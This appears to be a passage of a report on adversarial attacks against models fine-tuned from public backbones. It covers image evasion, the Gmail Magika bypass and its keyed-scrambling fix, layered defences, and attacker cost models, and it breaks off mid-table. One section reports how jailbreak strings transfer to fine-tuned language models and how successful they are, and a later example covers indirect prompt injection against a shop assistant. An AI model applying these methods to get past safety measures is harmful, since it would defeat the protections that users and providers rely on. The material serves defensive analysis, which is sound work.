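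Suppose a backbone describes each picture with two features, and one picture has the features (0.9, 0.1). An attacker finds a faint change that turns them into (0.2, 0.8). One company accepts pictures whose first feature is larger than the second. Another accepts pictures for which twice the first feature minus the second is at least 0.5. Both accept the original picture and reject the altered one, although the attacker knew neither rule. But if a third company accepts pictures whose features add up to at least 0.5, the attack fails, because the total is still 1.

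A company can also train all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. This often changes the backbone only slightly, because training starts from the public weights and may be short. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with a single pass over each set of examples. LoRA, a popular cheaper method, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Companies fine-tune to keep what the backbone has learned, but this also keeps any faint patterns the backbone relies on that an attacker can reverse.

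### Attacks that use only the backbone

Bolun Wang and colleagues described an early attack of this kind in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018). *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) explains that they altered one image until its features resembled those of another, so that the company's classifier would confuse the two. The recent attacks that use public CLIP encoders against commercial chatbots rely on much the same idea. According to Huang and Chen, the 2018 attack worked only if the company had left the backbone frozen and the attacker had an example of the image to imitate. Later researchers showed that an attacker could fool such a classifier using only the public model.

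An attacker who will accept any wrong answer doesn't need an image to imitate. It is enough to push the picture's features as far as possible from where they started:

maximise 1 − cos(B(x + d), B(x)), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

In the two-feature example, the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.35, so the distance is about 0.65. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call this a backbone attack and carry it out with Projected Gradient Descent. They start from a small random change because the distance is at its minimum at the original picture, so the gradient there is zero. The formula doesn't use the company's classifier, categories or training data.

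Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones on four everyday datasets. They fine-tuned in four ways, training either all the weights or only the new layers, and adding either one new layer or three. They used each classifier in turn as the target and others from the same backbone as surrogates, making about 20,000 comparisons. The surrogates differed from the target in known ways, so the researchers could measure how much each piece of information about the target helped an attacker.

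Knowing whether the company had trained all the weights or only the new layers helped attackers most. Knowing the training dataset helped second most, and knowing the number of new layers hardly helped. Yet the backbone attack, which uses none of this information, beat attacks using almost all the surrogates and was nearly as effective as white-box attacks. A surrogate probably directs the attack at features that matter to its own classifier, which may not matter to the target model, while the backbone attack disrupts the features generally.

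In another test, the researchers compared the backbone attack with attacks using surrogates that matched the target in everything except the batch size, the number of examples processed at each training step. On average, knowing the public weights was at least as useful as knowing all the other training details. A company that names its backbone but keeps its data and settings secret may therefore be revealing the information most useful to an attacker.

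The evidence that backbone attacks also beat strong black-box attacks is much weaker. Arakelyan and colleagues compared their attacks with Square Attack but allowed it only 10 queries per image, whereas it averaged 2,317 in one of the comparisons by Suya and colleagues. The 10-query comparison shows that the public weights help an attacker more than 10 queries do, which is useful to an attacker who can't query the target, but it doesn't show that they help as much as thousands of queries would.

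Arakelyan and colleagues present the comparisons with black-box and white-box attacks in charts, without exact figures, but they give average error rates under transferred attacks for each backbone. The rates range from 48% to 90% on a set of pictures with ten categories, from 64% to 99% on one with a hundred, from 25% to 50% on flowers, and from 44% to 50% on cats and dogs. They include pictures that the target model would have got wrong without an attack. On the ten- and hundred-category sets, the highest rates are for backbones trained to colour in black-and-white photographs, which may have been poor classifiers even without an attack. The backbones are also old. Some use AlexNet, a design from 2012, and the newest date from about 2021.

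*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had already reported higher rates on vision transformers, a newer type of image model. The attack looks for the layers of the backbone that are easiest to disrupt, instead of using only its final features. The tests covered three ways of training the backbone and ten datasets, and changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The targets' average error rate was 93.1% after full fine-tuning and 95.2% after LoRA. On the datasets with ten categories, random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so many of these targets did no better. In a separate test of three model sizes, the rate fell from 93% for the smallest to 75% for the largest.

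The attacks also harmed models other than classifiers. An attack prepared on a backbone cut the accuracy score of an object detector built on it from 51.5 to 35.6. The score of a model that outlines the objects in a scene fell from 48.1 to 15.5 on the usual measure.

### Language models inherit jailbreaks

Jailbreak strings fitted to one language model often fail on others, as the Llama 2 example from Lin, Li and colleagues showed. They transfer better if the target was fine-tuned from the model they were made on. Tan and colleagues, who tested this on eight public language models, report that *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) had already found the same for image models.

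They started from the chat versions, which already refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each separately on five sets of harmless examples covering general instructions, coding and maths. The resulting models still refused nearly all of 100 undisguised harmful requests. The researchers then added strings, found by gradient search, to the requests. The table shows the average share of requests that succeeded on the five fine-tuned versions of each public model, by the source of the strings.

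| Public parent | Made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | Made on the public parent | Made on the fine-tuned target | The paper's own method, without the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.2% | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.6% | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 19.0% | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 9.0% | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
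| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.8% | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 21.8% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

Vicuna is a descendant of Llama 2. Strings made on these two related models worked on 40.2% of requests to the descendants of Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6% of requests to Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same developer and family. The vulnerability a fine-tuned model inherits therefore seems to depend on the particular weights it started from. However, the DeepSeek descendants were slightly more vulnerable to the Llama strings than to those made on their own parent.

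A string made by ordinary gradient search on the public parent was only about a third to a half as likely to work as one made on the target itself. The paper's own method did much better because it searches for jailbreaks likely to survive fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues found that a simple classifier using the public model's internal state could predict whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen descendant. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right at least about 75% of the time. This weakens Katzir and Elovici's argument that attackers can't predict transfer, at least when the attacker knows the target's parent.

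These results come from the method's inventors, who fine-tuned the attacker's practice models and the targets in the same way. They report similar success when they varied the learning rate and the number of training passes. The method also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on models with 70 billion weights, but they tested those only with LoRA fine-tuning. All eight parent models in the table now have successors, and the paper does not show how well the newest ones resist the attack.

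### Does heavier fine-tuning help?

*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) advises companies to change the backbone considerably, because the early attacks relied on the backbone staying mostly the same. Later experiments suggest that ordinary full fine-tuning often doesn't change it enough.

For language models, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues' method had a success rate at most 4 percentage points higher against LoRA than against full fine-tuning on the same examples. A further round of training on human preferences lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points, but the attack still worked more than half the time on every model.

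The evidence on images is less consistent. In experiments by Arakelyan and colleagues, training all the weights made surrogates much less useful to the attacker, but the backbone attack remained effective. Zheng and colleagues' averages for full fine-tuning and LoRA differ by only about two points, but some individual results differ much more. When they fine-tuned one backbone to read house numbers, the attack caused errors on 37% of pictures after full fine-tuning and 78% after LoRA. With another backbone on the same task, the attack caused more errors after full fine-tuning (90%) than after LoRA (82%).

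A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning all the weights has protected its model. It can test this fairly cheaply by running a backbone attack on the model before release. Training for much longer, or on far more data, might make the model differ more from the public one, but it would also reduce the savings from starting with a public model.

### Finding out which backbone a company used

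Hiding the backbone's name doesn't work if the attacker has the model file. Huang and Chen collected 63,112 Android apps from Google Play and found 394 that contained models in Google's format for phones. They set aside apps that only used Google's standard vision tools, which left 114. They then compared the structure and weights of the models in these apps, layer by layer, with those of models in a public library. They found models fine-tuned from public ones in 53 of the apps.

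The researchers couldn't calculate gradients directly because of the file format, so they built a surrogate from the same backbone with the same kind of fine-tuning. Using it, they fooled 38 of the 53 apps (71.7%). An app for recognising skin cancer misread 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, and an app that reads out the value of banknotes for people with impaired vision failed on 28 of 50 altered pictures. Some attacks failed because the app didn't include a list of its categories, or because the researchers couldn't find enough suitable pictures. The apps date from 2022 or earlier, so developers have probably changed many of them since.

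Huang and Chen used information from inside the apps, so the 71.7% doesn't measure the risk to a model on a company's own server. In their laboratory tests, attacks prepared on the public model alone succeeded 4% to 34% of the time, compared with 12% to 78% for attacks prepared on their surrogates.

Those figures are probably lower than those for backbone attacks because the simple attack tried to change the public model's own answer, such as its label for a flower, and that answer may have little to do with the company's categories. A backbone attack disrupts the features that both models use. Huang and Chen also counted only pictures that the target had classified correctly before the attack, so the same attack would get a lower rate by their count than by Zheng and colleagues'.

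If the model runs on a server, the attacker has to infer its origin. Companies often name the technology they use in blog posts, and a public model's licence may require them to name the model. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) treats identifying the backbone as a separate attack. An attacker could also try adversarial examples made on several likely backbones and see which work best, though this requires some access to the target's outputs.

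An attacker may be able to guess which public model an app's model was fine-tuned from, because developers tend to choose the same few. Of the 56 fine-tuned models that Huang and Chen found in apps, 24 came from the first two versions of MobileNet, a family of small image models. An attacker who always guessed MobileNet would have been right 43% of the time.

An attack can still work when the attacker guesses the wrong parent model. When Tan and colleagues used their method on the wrong parent, its success rate was often above 60%. The rate varied a good deal with the parent used, and jailbreaks made on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% against models fine-tuned from other parents. Hiding the parent is easy and probably lowers an attacker's chances, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

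### Changing what the company inherits

A company can process inputs privately before they reach the backbone, for example by cropping, resizing or compressing pictures in an unusual way. An attacker who doesn't know these steps can't calculate exactly what the backbone will receive. The cloud tests by Wu and colleagues showed that even ordinary resizing and compression can make attacks harder. But attackers can optimise a picture to survive many likely transformations, as Zhang and colleagues did with CLIP. The company can't distort its inputs too much without losing accuracy, so the attacker has a limited range of transformations to prepare for.

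Tan and colleagues propose that companies alter the backbone before fine-tuning it and keep the exact changes secret. Their defence reorders units inside the network and rescales some of its weights, with matching changes elsewhere to keep the model's answers the same. On the descendants of four public models, this cut the success rate of their attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. With the best existing defence they tested on each, the attack still succeeded 47–67% of the time. They report that their own defence caused no noticeable loss of quality on normal tasks.

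It is unclear why this defence would work so well. The altered copy gives the same answers as the public model, so any jailbreak that works on the public model will also work on the copy until fine-tuning begins. Reordering the units shouldn't affect fine-tuning, since ordinary training treats a unit the same wherever it sits. Rescaling can affect it, because a step of a given size matters more to a small weight than to a large one, and this may explain the benefit. Other researchers would need to reproduce the result before a company relied on it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected model might be able to work out the secret changes. Without that model, an attacker who tried ten random guesses reached a success rate of about 30% with the best one, and each guess took around 12 hours of GPU time.

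Companies can also choose a backbone that resists attacks, since fine-tuned models inherit strengths as well as weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues tested a backbone whose developers had used adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. Error rates under their attack fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. In this case, full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did give somewhat better protection than LoRA.

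If no resistant backbone suits the task, a company can include adversarial examples in its own fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pictures in ten categories. Models trained on examples from their attack were right 88% to 95% of the time under that attack. With two of the three backbones, these models were 7 and 9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than models trained on examples from a weaker attack. But the models trained on the weaker examples were right only about a quarter of the time under Zheng and colleagues' attack. These tests covered attacks prepared on the backbone, and an attacker who can query the finished model may still find other weaknesses.

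Huang and Chen suggest building several models from different backbones and combining their outputs by vote. An attacker who knows only one of the backbones may fool only the model built on it, which the others would outvote. However, attackers can prepare examples on several backbones at once, and the company has to pay to run every model.

### What a bespoke model gains and still lacks

The studies of backbone attacks don't include models trained from scratch for comparison, so they show how much an attacker gains from knowing which public model a target was fine-tuned from, but not whether the target would have been safer if trained from scratch. The 2020 medical experiment described in the previous section is more direct evidence. With few eye photographs to train on, models trained from scratch were hard to attack but too inaccurate for a hospital to use, while models first trained on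 everyday photographs were accurate but easy to attack. Patients would almost certainly be better off with the accurate model, since an inaccurate one makes mistakes every day and an attack may never happen.

A hospital with ten times as many photographs could train a model from scratch to nearly the same accuracy, without inheriting anything from a public model. Attackers could still make that model less accurate by using a surrogate model trained on other patients' photographs.

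Models trained from scratch can also share features with public models because they learn from similar data. Pictures prepared on public CLIP encoders fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own models and keep the weights secret. If a smaller company trains a standard design on public photographs, its model will probably share many weaknesses with public models. The model may differ more if the company uses unusual data, such as readings from its own factory sensors.

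Public models usually have an advantage in maintenance too. Many people test a popular backbone, and its users can benefit from what they find, whereas a company with a bespoke model has to look for flaws itself. Published flaws also help attackers, but a company can move to a new backbone fairly quickly. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights in about 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Attack strings that worked on 40.2% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 7B worked on 1.4% for Llama 3 8B, which suggests that moving can make old attacks nearly useless, but the attacker can download the new model too and start again. Companies that never update are worse off, because an attack on their backbone keeps working for as long as they use it.

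The main drawback of fine-tuning a popular public model is that one attack may work on many companies. A spammer who wants to reach as many mailboxes as possible could prepare messages on that model and send them to every company whose filter is built on it, without caring which filters fail. If each company trained its own filter from scratch, the spammer would have to study each one separately. Each company suffers only part of the harm from this shared weakness, so it may reasonably choose the popular model even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

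A company has the strongest security reason to train a model from scratch when outsiders can't query the model, because a public backbone may then be an attacker's best source of information. A hospital with plenty of its own scans and a closed system might gain a good deal. A photo service that anyone can query would gain much less, since an attacker could make up for the missing backbone with a few thousand queries costing a few dollars in total.

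## What must an attacker beat when the model is one part of a larger system?

An attacker has to get the altered input past every other check in the system, and the input must still have its intended effect afterward. Extra checks usually make an attack harder. However, some models determine which checks an input goes through, and an attacker who fools one of them can avoid a check that would have caught the attack. Gmail used a model like this to sort email attachments.

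### How a sorting model became a weak point in Gmail

Running the best malware scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages. It first compares each file with signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. If none match, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Gmail identifies the type partly with Magika, a neural network that Google has released publicly. Google reports that Magika identifies file types 12% better than older rule-based tools, so 11% more files reach specialised scanners.

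Gmail uses Magika to identify file types, not to detect malware, and Magika's developers never claimed that it could withstand attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which is probably much harder than fooling Magika.

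To take some invented figures, suppose the PDF scanner catches 95% of the malicious PDFs it receives, while the other scanners catch 5%. If Magika always identifies the type correctly, 5% of malicious PDFs get through. If an attacker can mislead it 90% of the time, the share rises to

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The PDF scanner is as good as before, but most of the attacker's files no longer reach it.

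### Changing a file without breaking it

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues had its weights, so they could calculate how strongly each of these bytes affected the answer. They adapted a gradient search that two of them had helped develop for jailbreaking chatbots. At each step, the search picks the most influential bytes, tries new values for them, and keeps the change that pushes Magika furthest towards a wrong answer.

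At first the researchers ignored whether the altered files would still open. They tested ten files of each type Magika recognised, 1,130 in all, and changing five bytes was enough to mislead it about 90% of the time. But a file altered this way may be useless. An operating system often checks the first few bytes to choose a program for opening the file, and a PDF normally has to begin with something like "%PDF-1.5". Many formats also record the size or position of their parts, so one wrong byte can make the file unreadable.

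Nasr and colleagues therefore changed only bytes that programs ignore. JavaScript and PDF files can contain comments, PNG pictures can contain text notes, and a ZIP archive contains file names that an attacker can choose. In most common formats, an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file. The researchers tested this approach on seven formats, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always worked. The study used the same 1,130 files throughout, which suggests that this test covered only about 70 of them. The researchers confirmed that malware still worked after the changes only for the files in their Gmail demonstration.

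Nobody looks at the comments inside a PDF, so an attacker can change a thousand bytes there as safely as ten. The limit is which bytes the attacker can change without breaking the file.

Attacks on cameras and microphones have different constraints. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses a printed sticker that, worn on a hat, stops a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. The sticker worked much less well on other recognition models, and it might draw a guard's attention to the wearer. The paper also discusses a sound that makes a voice recognition system accept the wrong speaker. This attack seems to require a room of known size and a fixed distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone. A bank could block most such attempts by accepting calls only from registered phones.

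### From fooling Magika to delivering malware

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail was using the public version of Magika, so they emailed several files and compared Gmail's behaviour with that version's outputs. The weights were the same, which gave them white-box access without breaking into anything. An outsider with two free email accounts could probably have discovered this too.

They then tried to send a malicious PDF through Gmail. Misleading Magika was only one of the things they had to do.

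| Obstacle | How the researchers dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Signatures of known malware | Chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed |
| Rules based on the file extension | Removed ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail seems to send any file with that extension straight to its PDF scanner |
| Older tools that identify file types by fixed patterns | Altered the file to mislead these too |
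| Magika | Changed bytes that don't affect how the PDF opens |
| The recipient's computer | Used Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that still recognised the file as a PDF |

Gmail delivered the email to a second account that the researchers controlled. They got the Gmail team's permission first and sent no malware to anyone else.

This was a proof of concept, and the researchers don't report how often such an email would get through. The 90% success rate is against Magika alone. Removing the extension also makes the attachment less useful to a criminal, because Windows uses the extension to choose a program. A recipient on Windows would have to rename the file or pick a program by hand. Some would do that if the email gave a convincing reason, but others would give up or become suspicious.

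Gmail may also have checks that it didn't run on this email. An undated set of slides from a Google talk, *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, describes sandboxes as an additional check used where needed. A sandbox opens a suspicious file in an isolated environment and records what it does, so changing the file's apparent type might not be enough to get past it.

### How much would secret weights have helped?

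Nasr and colleagues next tested what would happen if Gmail used a private version of Magika. They assumed that an attacker would still know its design and could train surrogates on files similar to Google's.

The simplest option was to train the same network again from a different random start. An attacker with one surrogate then succeeded only 35% of the time when changing 10 bytes, compared with about 90% for an attacker with the real weights. But the attacker could train more surrogates and look for changes that worked on all of them, which helps for the same reasons as it does with images. With more surrogates, the success rate approached that of an attack with the real weights. Giving the private model a different design also made attacks harder, but a larger and more varied set of surrogates could make up some of the difference.

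The researchers also made the private model read slightly different parts of each file. With up to 4,096 surrogates that each read different parts, attackers could still succeed more than 90% of the time. They could save some of that work by submitting test files with shifted contents and watching how the model classified them. This would be harder in Gmail, which doesn't show users Magika's classifications.

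Adversarial training did more harm to accuracy on normal files. A model trained to withstand changes to 10 bytes was 97% accurate, compared with 99% for the original, and training for 15 bytes reduced accuracy to below 90%. At Gmail's scale, a loss of two percentage points could affect millions of people. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

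Google eventually chose to scramble the bytes with a secret key before Magika reads them. It uses a weakened form of AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles each 16-byte block of data in several rounds. Full encryption would destroy the patterns Magika needs, because changing one bit of a block would change the whole block unpredictably. Google therefore uses a single round. In standard AES, one round spreads a change in one byte to only four bytes, and identical blocks still match each other afterwards, so a model can learn to recognise file types from the scrambled data. Nasr and colleagues report little loss of accuracy with one round and a significant loss with more.

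An attacker who doesn't know the key can train surrogates with other keys, but those surrogates respond differently to changes in the file. The researchers trained 512 of them and succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. Some of those successes may not have been due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random can also mislead the model. With the invented scanner figures from before, a 20% chance of misleading Magika would let 23% of the malicious PDFs through instead of 86%.

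This is a large improvement, but attackers could still exceed the 20% figure. They can often change far more than 50 bytes without damaging the file, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes doesn't measure an attacker's real effort. Attackers can also try again with new files, although repeatedly emailing malware to a test account might get the account closed.

The defence also depends on keeping the key secret. Someone who obtained the key and the new weights could run a white-box attack again, and Google would have to retrain the model to change the key. But the rest of the method doesn't need to be secret, so the defence is easier to protect than a system whose whole design does. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and the researchers report that their original attacks no longer work there.

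### Getting past every layer at Facebook

In Gmail, a mistake by one model let a file avoid a stronger check, but in Facebook's system for stopping spam, an attacker normally has to get past every layer. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers.

The first layer looks for automation, such as scripts that post hundreds of pictures. The second checks how the user got access, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks for unusual patterns in activity, such as how quickly an account acts and how it interacts with other people. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using models that detect things like nudity or hate speech, and researchers usually attack these models.

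Another component selects the response, which may be to remove the post, ban the user, ask them to prove they are human, or wait to see what happens. The layers also share information. For example, if an account looks slightly suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can limit how often it posts.

This arrangement especially hinders attacks that rely on many queries. HopSkipJump, the decision-based attack described earlier, needed a median of 1,752 queries to alter one picture in the laboratory. On Facebook, an attacker would have to upload that many near-copies without looking like a bot or a spammer. They also wouldn't know why a post had disappeared, so if Facebook removed it because of the account, they might wrongly conclude that the content model had rejected the picture.

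Such mistakes make it harder to estimate a gradient. Suppose the other layers randomly block half of the test pictures that the content model would have accepted. This halves the signal in the attacker's average but leaves the random noise about the same. Noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of queries, so the attacker needs roughly four times as many queries for an equally good estimate. The extra queries also give the first three layers more activity to detect.

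The layers offer much less protection against someone who prepares a picture elsewhere and posts it once than against a spammer, who has to get past all four to post thousands. The first three layers may not flag a person using their own account by hand, so the content model has to catch the picture. As earlier sections described, pictures made on public models have fooled commercial filters on the first attempt, so someone who wants to post one banned picture may need little more than a good transfer attack.

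Apruzzese and colleagues explain how the system works but don't measure how much abuse each layer stops. Their description dates from 2022, and Meta has probably replaced many of the models since then. They warn that a complicated system isn't necessarily a strong one, and they describe attackers getting past a commercial phishing detector with simple tricks.

A larger system also gives attackers more parts to target. In one example from the review, researchers made pictures whose apparent content changed when the system resized them. The model correctly labelled the resized picture, but a person looking at the original would have seen something else. In another, researchers showed flat images of people to self-driving cars. The cars stopped because their makers had designed them to avoid hitting anyone, so the attackers got the result they wanted even though the system was following its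 rules.

### Can good design replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool. Robust models take much more computation to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A company can often reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

They support this with a simple cost calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the two models cost the same when

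z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

If attacks and ordinary errors cause equal losses, this simplifies to z = pA. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. Training costs make the robust model even less attractive.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a successful attack costs relative to an ordinary error. Training Magika against 10-byte changes reduced its accuracy from 99% to 97%. If attacks and ordinary errors cost the same, that loss would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks. If a successful attack cost 100 times as much, one attack in about 5,000 files would be enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves borrowed money beyond the reach of the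 courts.

It is also hard to know p, the share of files that are attacks. One suggestion is to check a random sample of the model's answers carefully. This is a good idea, but ruling out rare attacks takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one file in 5,000 was an attack, a company would have to check about 15,000 files and find no attacks. The share could also rise later if attackers heard that the system was easy to fool.

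For Magika, the formula overstates the benefit of the robust model. The adversarially trained model failed almost every time an attacker changed a few more bytes, but the formula assumes that adversarial training stops almost all attacks. Google would have accepted more everyday mistakes for very little protection. In this respect, the Gmail case supports Raff and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their own calculation does.

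The Gmail case gives less support to Raff and colleagues' estimate of how likely attacks are. They classify white-box evasion as "Impractical" for a typical company, because someone who knows that much about a system probably has easier ways to harm it. But the Gmail researchers downloaded the weights, which gave them no other way to harm Google. Raff and colleagues could reply that their definition of white-box access includes the training data, which Google kept private. The Gmail attack would then count as grey-box, which they classify as "Realistic". However, they also cite research in which grey-box attacks succeeded no more than 33% of the time. That is close to the 35% that Nasr and colleagues achieved with a single surrogate, but much lower than their rate with many.

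Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, companies whose models other companies build on, and products that customers can take apart to extract the model, such as Cylance's antivirus software. A publicly released model that screens email is similar enough to this last group that their advice would probably have led Google to take extra care, even though their general table might not have.

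The researchers recommend several design changes against evasion. A company can make users register with a credit card, add rules that don't use machine learning, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Gmail's rules on file extensions helped by forcing the researchers to send a more unusual-looking attachment. Google could go further by running several scanners on any file without an extension, which would require extra scanning only for those files. Retraining alone would have helped less, since attackers can train more surrogate models. Registration would hardly help, because anyone can send an email to a Gmail user.

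Google's solution falls between redesigning the system and making the model robust. It avoided most of the drawbacks of adversarial training, but Google still had to retrain the model. Raff and colleagues claim that most companies could manage with design changes alone, but this is uncertain because they rely on eight case studies and their own judgement of how likely each type of attack is, not on a survey of companies. In the Grosse survey, about a third of respondents described systems that met the conditions for black-box evasion, though many of those systems may offer attackers nothing worth having.

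### Do researchers assume attackers who are too powerful?

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers judge attacks and defences by different standards. A paper on an attack may assume that the attacker has the weights or can make unlimited queries. Reviewers often expect a defence to work against an attacker who knows all about it, and even against attacks not yet invented. Reviewers also tend to ignore protection outside the model, such as monitoring users. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had already complained in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most research examined models in isolation.

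Eykholt and colleagues describe an attack on a hospital model that looks for staff who open patients' records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes other requests to disguise the improper one. The attacker needs the model's weights and a good deal of the hospital's access log, which contains about 82,000 entries a week. They estimate that an attacker would need to know about 25,000 of these, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 a week. That comparison is rough, since one patient's visit can produce many entries and staff also see what their colleagues do. But Eykholt and colleagues are probably right that the attacker would need help from the IT department, and someone there might be able to bypass the model.

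They also tested how easily a company could notice an attacker's queries. Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials against a small image classifier that had undergone adversarial training, after an average of about 72 queries. When they added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, the attack succeeded before being noticed in only 13 trials. Sending 15 rounds of harmless pictures between the attack's rounds raised this to 19. With gaps of more than 35 rounds, the attack almost always worked, but an attacker would have to guess how many queries the detector stored.

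The detector raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands, but these came from research datasets, which may contain fewer near-copies than real users send. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send varied, harmless-looking queries to train a surrogate model and then prepare the attack offline.

That exception mattered in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues sent a few files to check which version of Magika was running, then did all the gradient calculations on their own computers. A detector that looked for hundreds of similar queries would have found almost nothing. Monitoring might still have caught someone who kept emailing altered malware between two new accounts, but it couldn't have stopped the attacker from working out which bytes to change.

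The Gmail case supports Eykholt and colleagues' view that an imperfect defence can be worth having. Google's keyed scrambling fails against an attacker who has the key and may fail against one who can make enough queries, but it made the known attack much harder and barely affected Gmail's users. A reviewer who demanded a model that nobody could fool might still reject it. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make sure that Magika was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack.

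To judge whether an attack is realistic, a company has to consider what an attacker could know about each part of its system. In 2025, an attacker targeting Gmail could have Magika's exact weights and partial knowledge of the rules on file extensions, but no access to the malware scanners. Assuming that the attacker knew everything would have exaggerated the danger. The attack that worked used white-box access to Magika, so a company that dismissed such access as unrealistic would have missed it.

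## Is an adversarial attack quicker or cheaper than a conventional break-in?

An adversarial attack is usually cheaper than a break-in if the attacker wants a model to make a wrong decision, such as letting a banned picture through. Fooling a model usually doesn't give the attacker a company's data or control of its computers. The main exception is an AI assistant that can read the company's files, because an attacker who misleads it may get some of what the files contain.

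It's hard to be more exact, because the main statistics on break-ins show how attackers got in, but not what they spent or how often they failed.

### How an attacker would choose

For each route to a goal, let p be the chance of success, G the gain from success, and C the cost, including the attacker's time and the expected losses from getting caught. The value of the route is

V = p × G − C.

A rational attacker picks the highest-value route to the goal, and leaves the target alone if no route is worth more than zero. Few criminals calculate this explicitly, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that they weigh costs against benefits in roughly this way. Researchers often don't consider costs, and 27% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed never mentioned them.

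For evasion, the attacker's time often costs much more than the queries. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky who relied on detailed knowledge of web pages, used 320 queries. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, a difference of about $10 at typical cloud prices. The winners finished on day 42, and a contestant working alone had finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners waited to see how their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their work, but even a few days of an expert's time costs far more than $10. The fourth-placed team had automated its queries, and its attack may have taken the least effort.

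In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, similarly argued that calculating an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many attacks with no obvious pattern in common. He also asked why his company should prioritise adversarial attacks when many simpler ones already got past detection.

### Three examples with invented figures

The figures in these examples are only illustrative. They show which facts would change an attacker's choice.

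Suppose a criminal could steal a shop's customer records and sell them for $50,000. Tricking an employee into revealing a password costs $1,000 and works 10% of the time, for an expected profit of 0.1 × $50,000 − $1,000 = $4,000. Using an unpatched software flaw costs $500 and works 5% of the time, for an expected profit of $2,000. An adversarial example that fools the shop's fraud check would get an order approved but wouldn't give the criminal the records, and neither would model extraction or membership inference.

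If the shop has an assistant that can look up customers, the criminal could instead try an indirect prompt injection. If the attack costs $300 and has a 5% chance of revealing $20,000 worth of records, its expected profit is $700. That is less than the expected profit from the break-ins, but the order would change if the assistant could reach the whole database or was easier to mislead.

Suppose a fraudster wants to get orders past a model that checks for fraud. Each order uses $50 worth of stolen card details and earns $500 if it goes through. Imitating an ordinary customer works 40% of the time. Spending $3,000 to work out what the model misses raises the success rate to 60%. A break-in to switch off the check costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of working, but if it works, every order goes through.

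| Route | Value for one order | Value for 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
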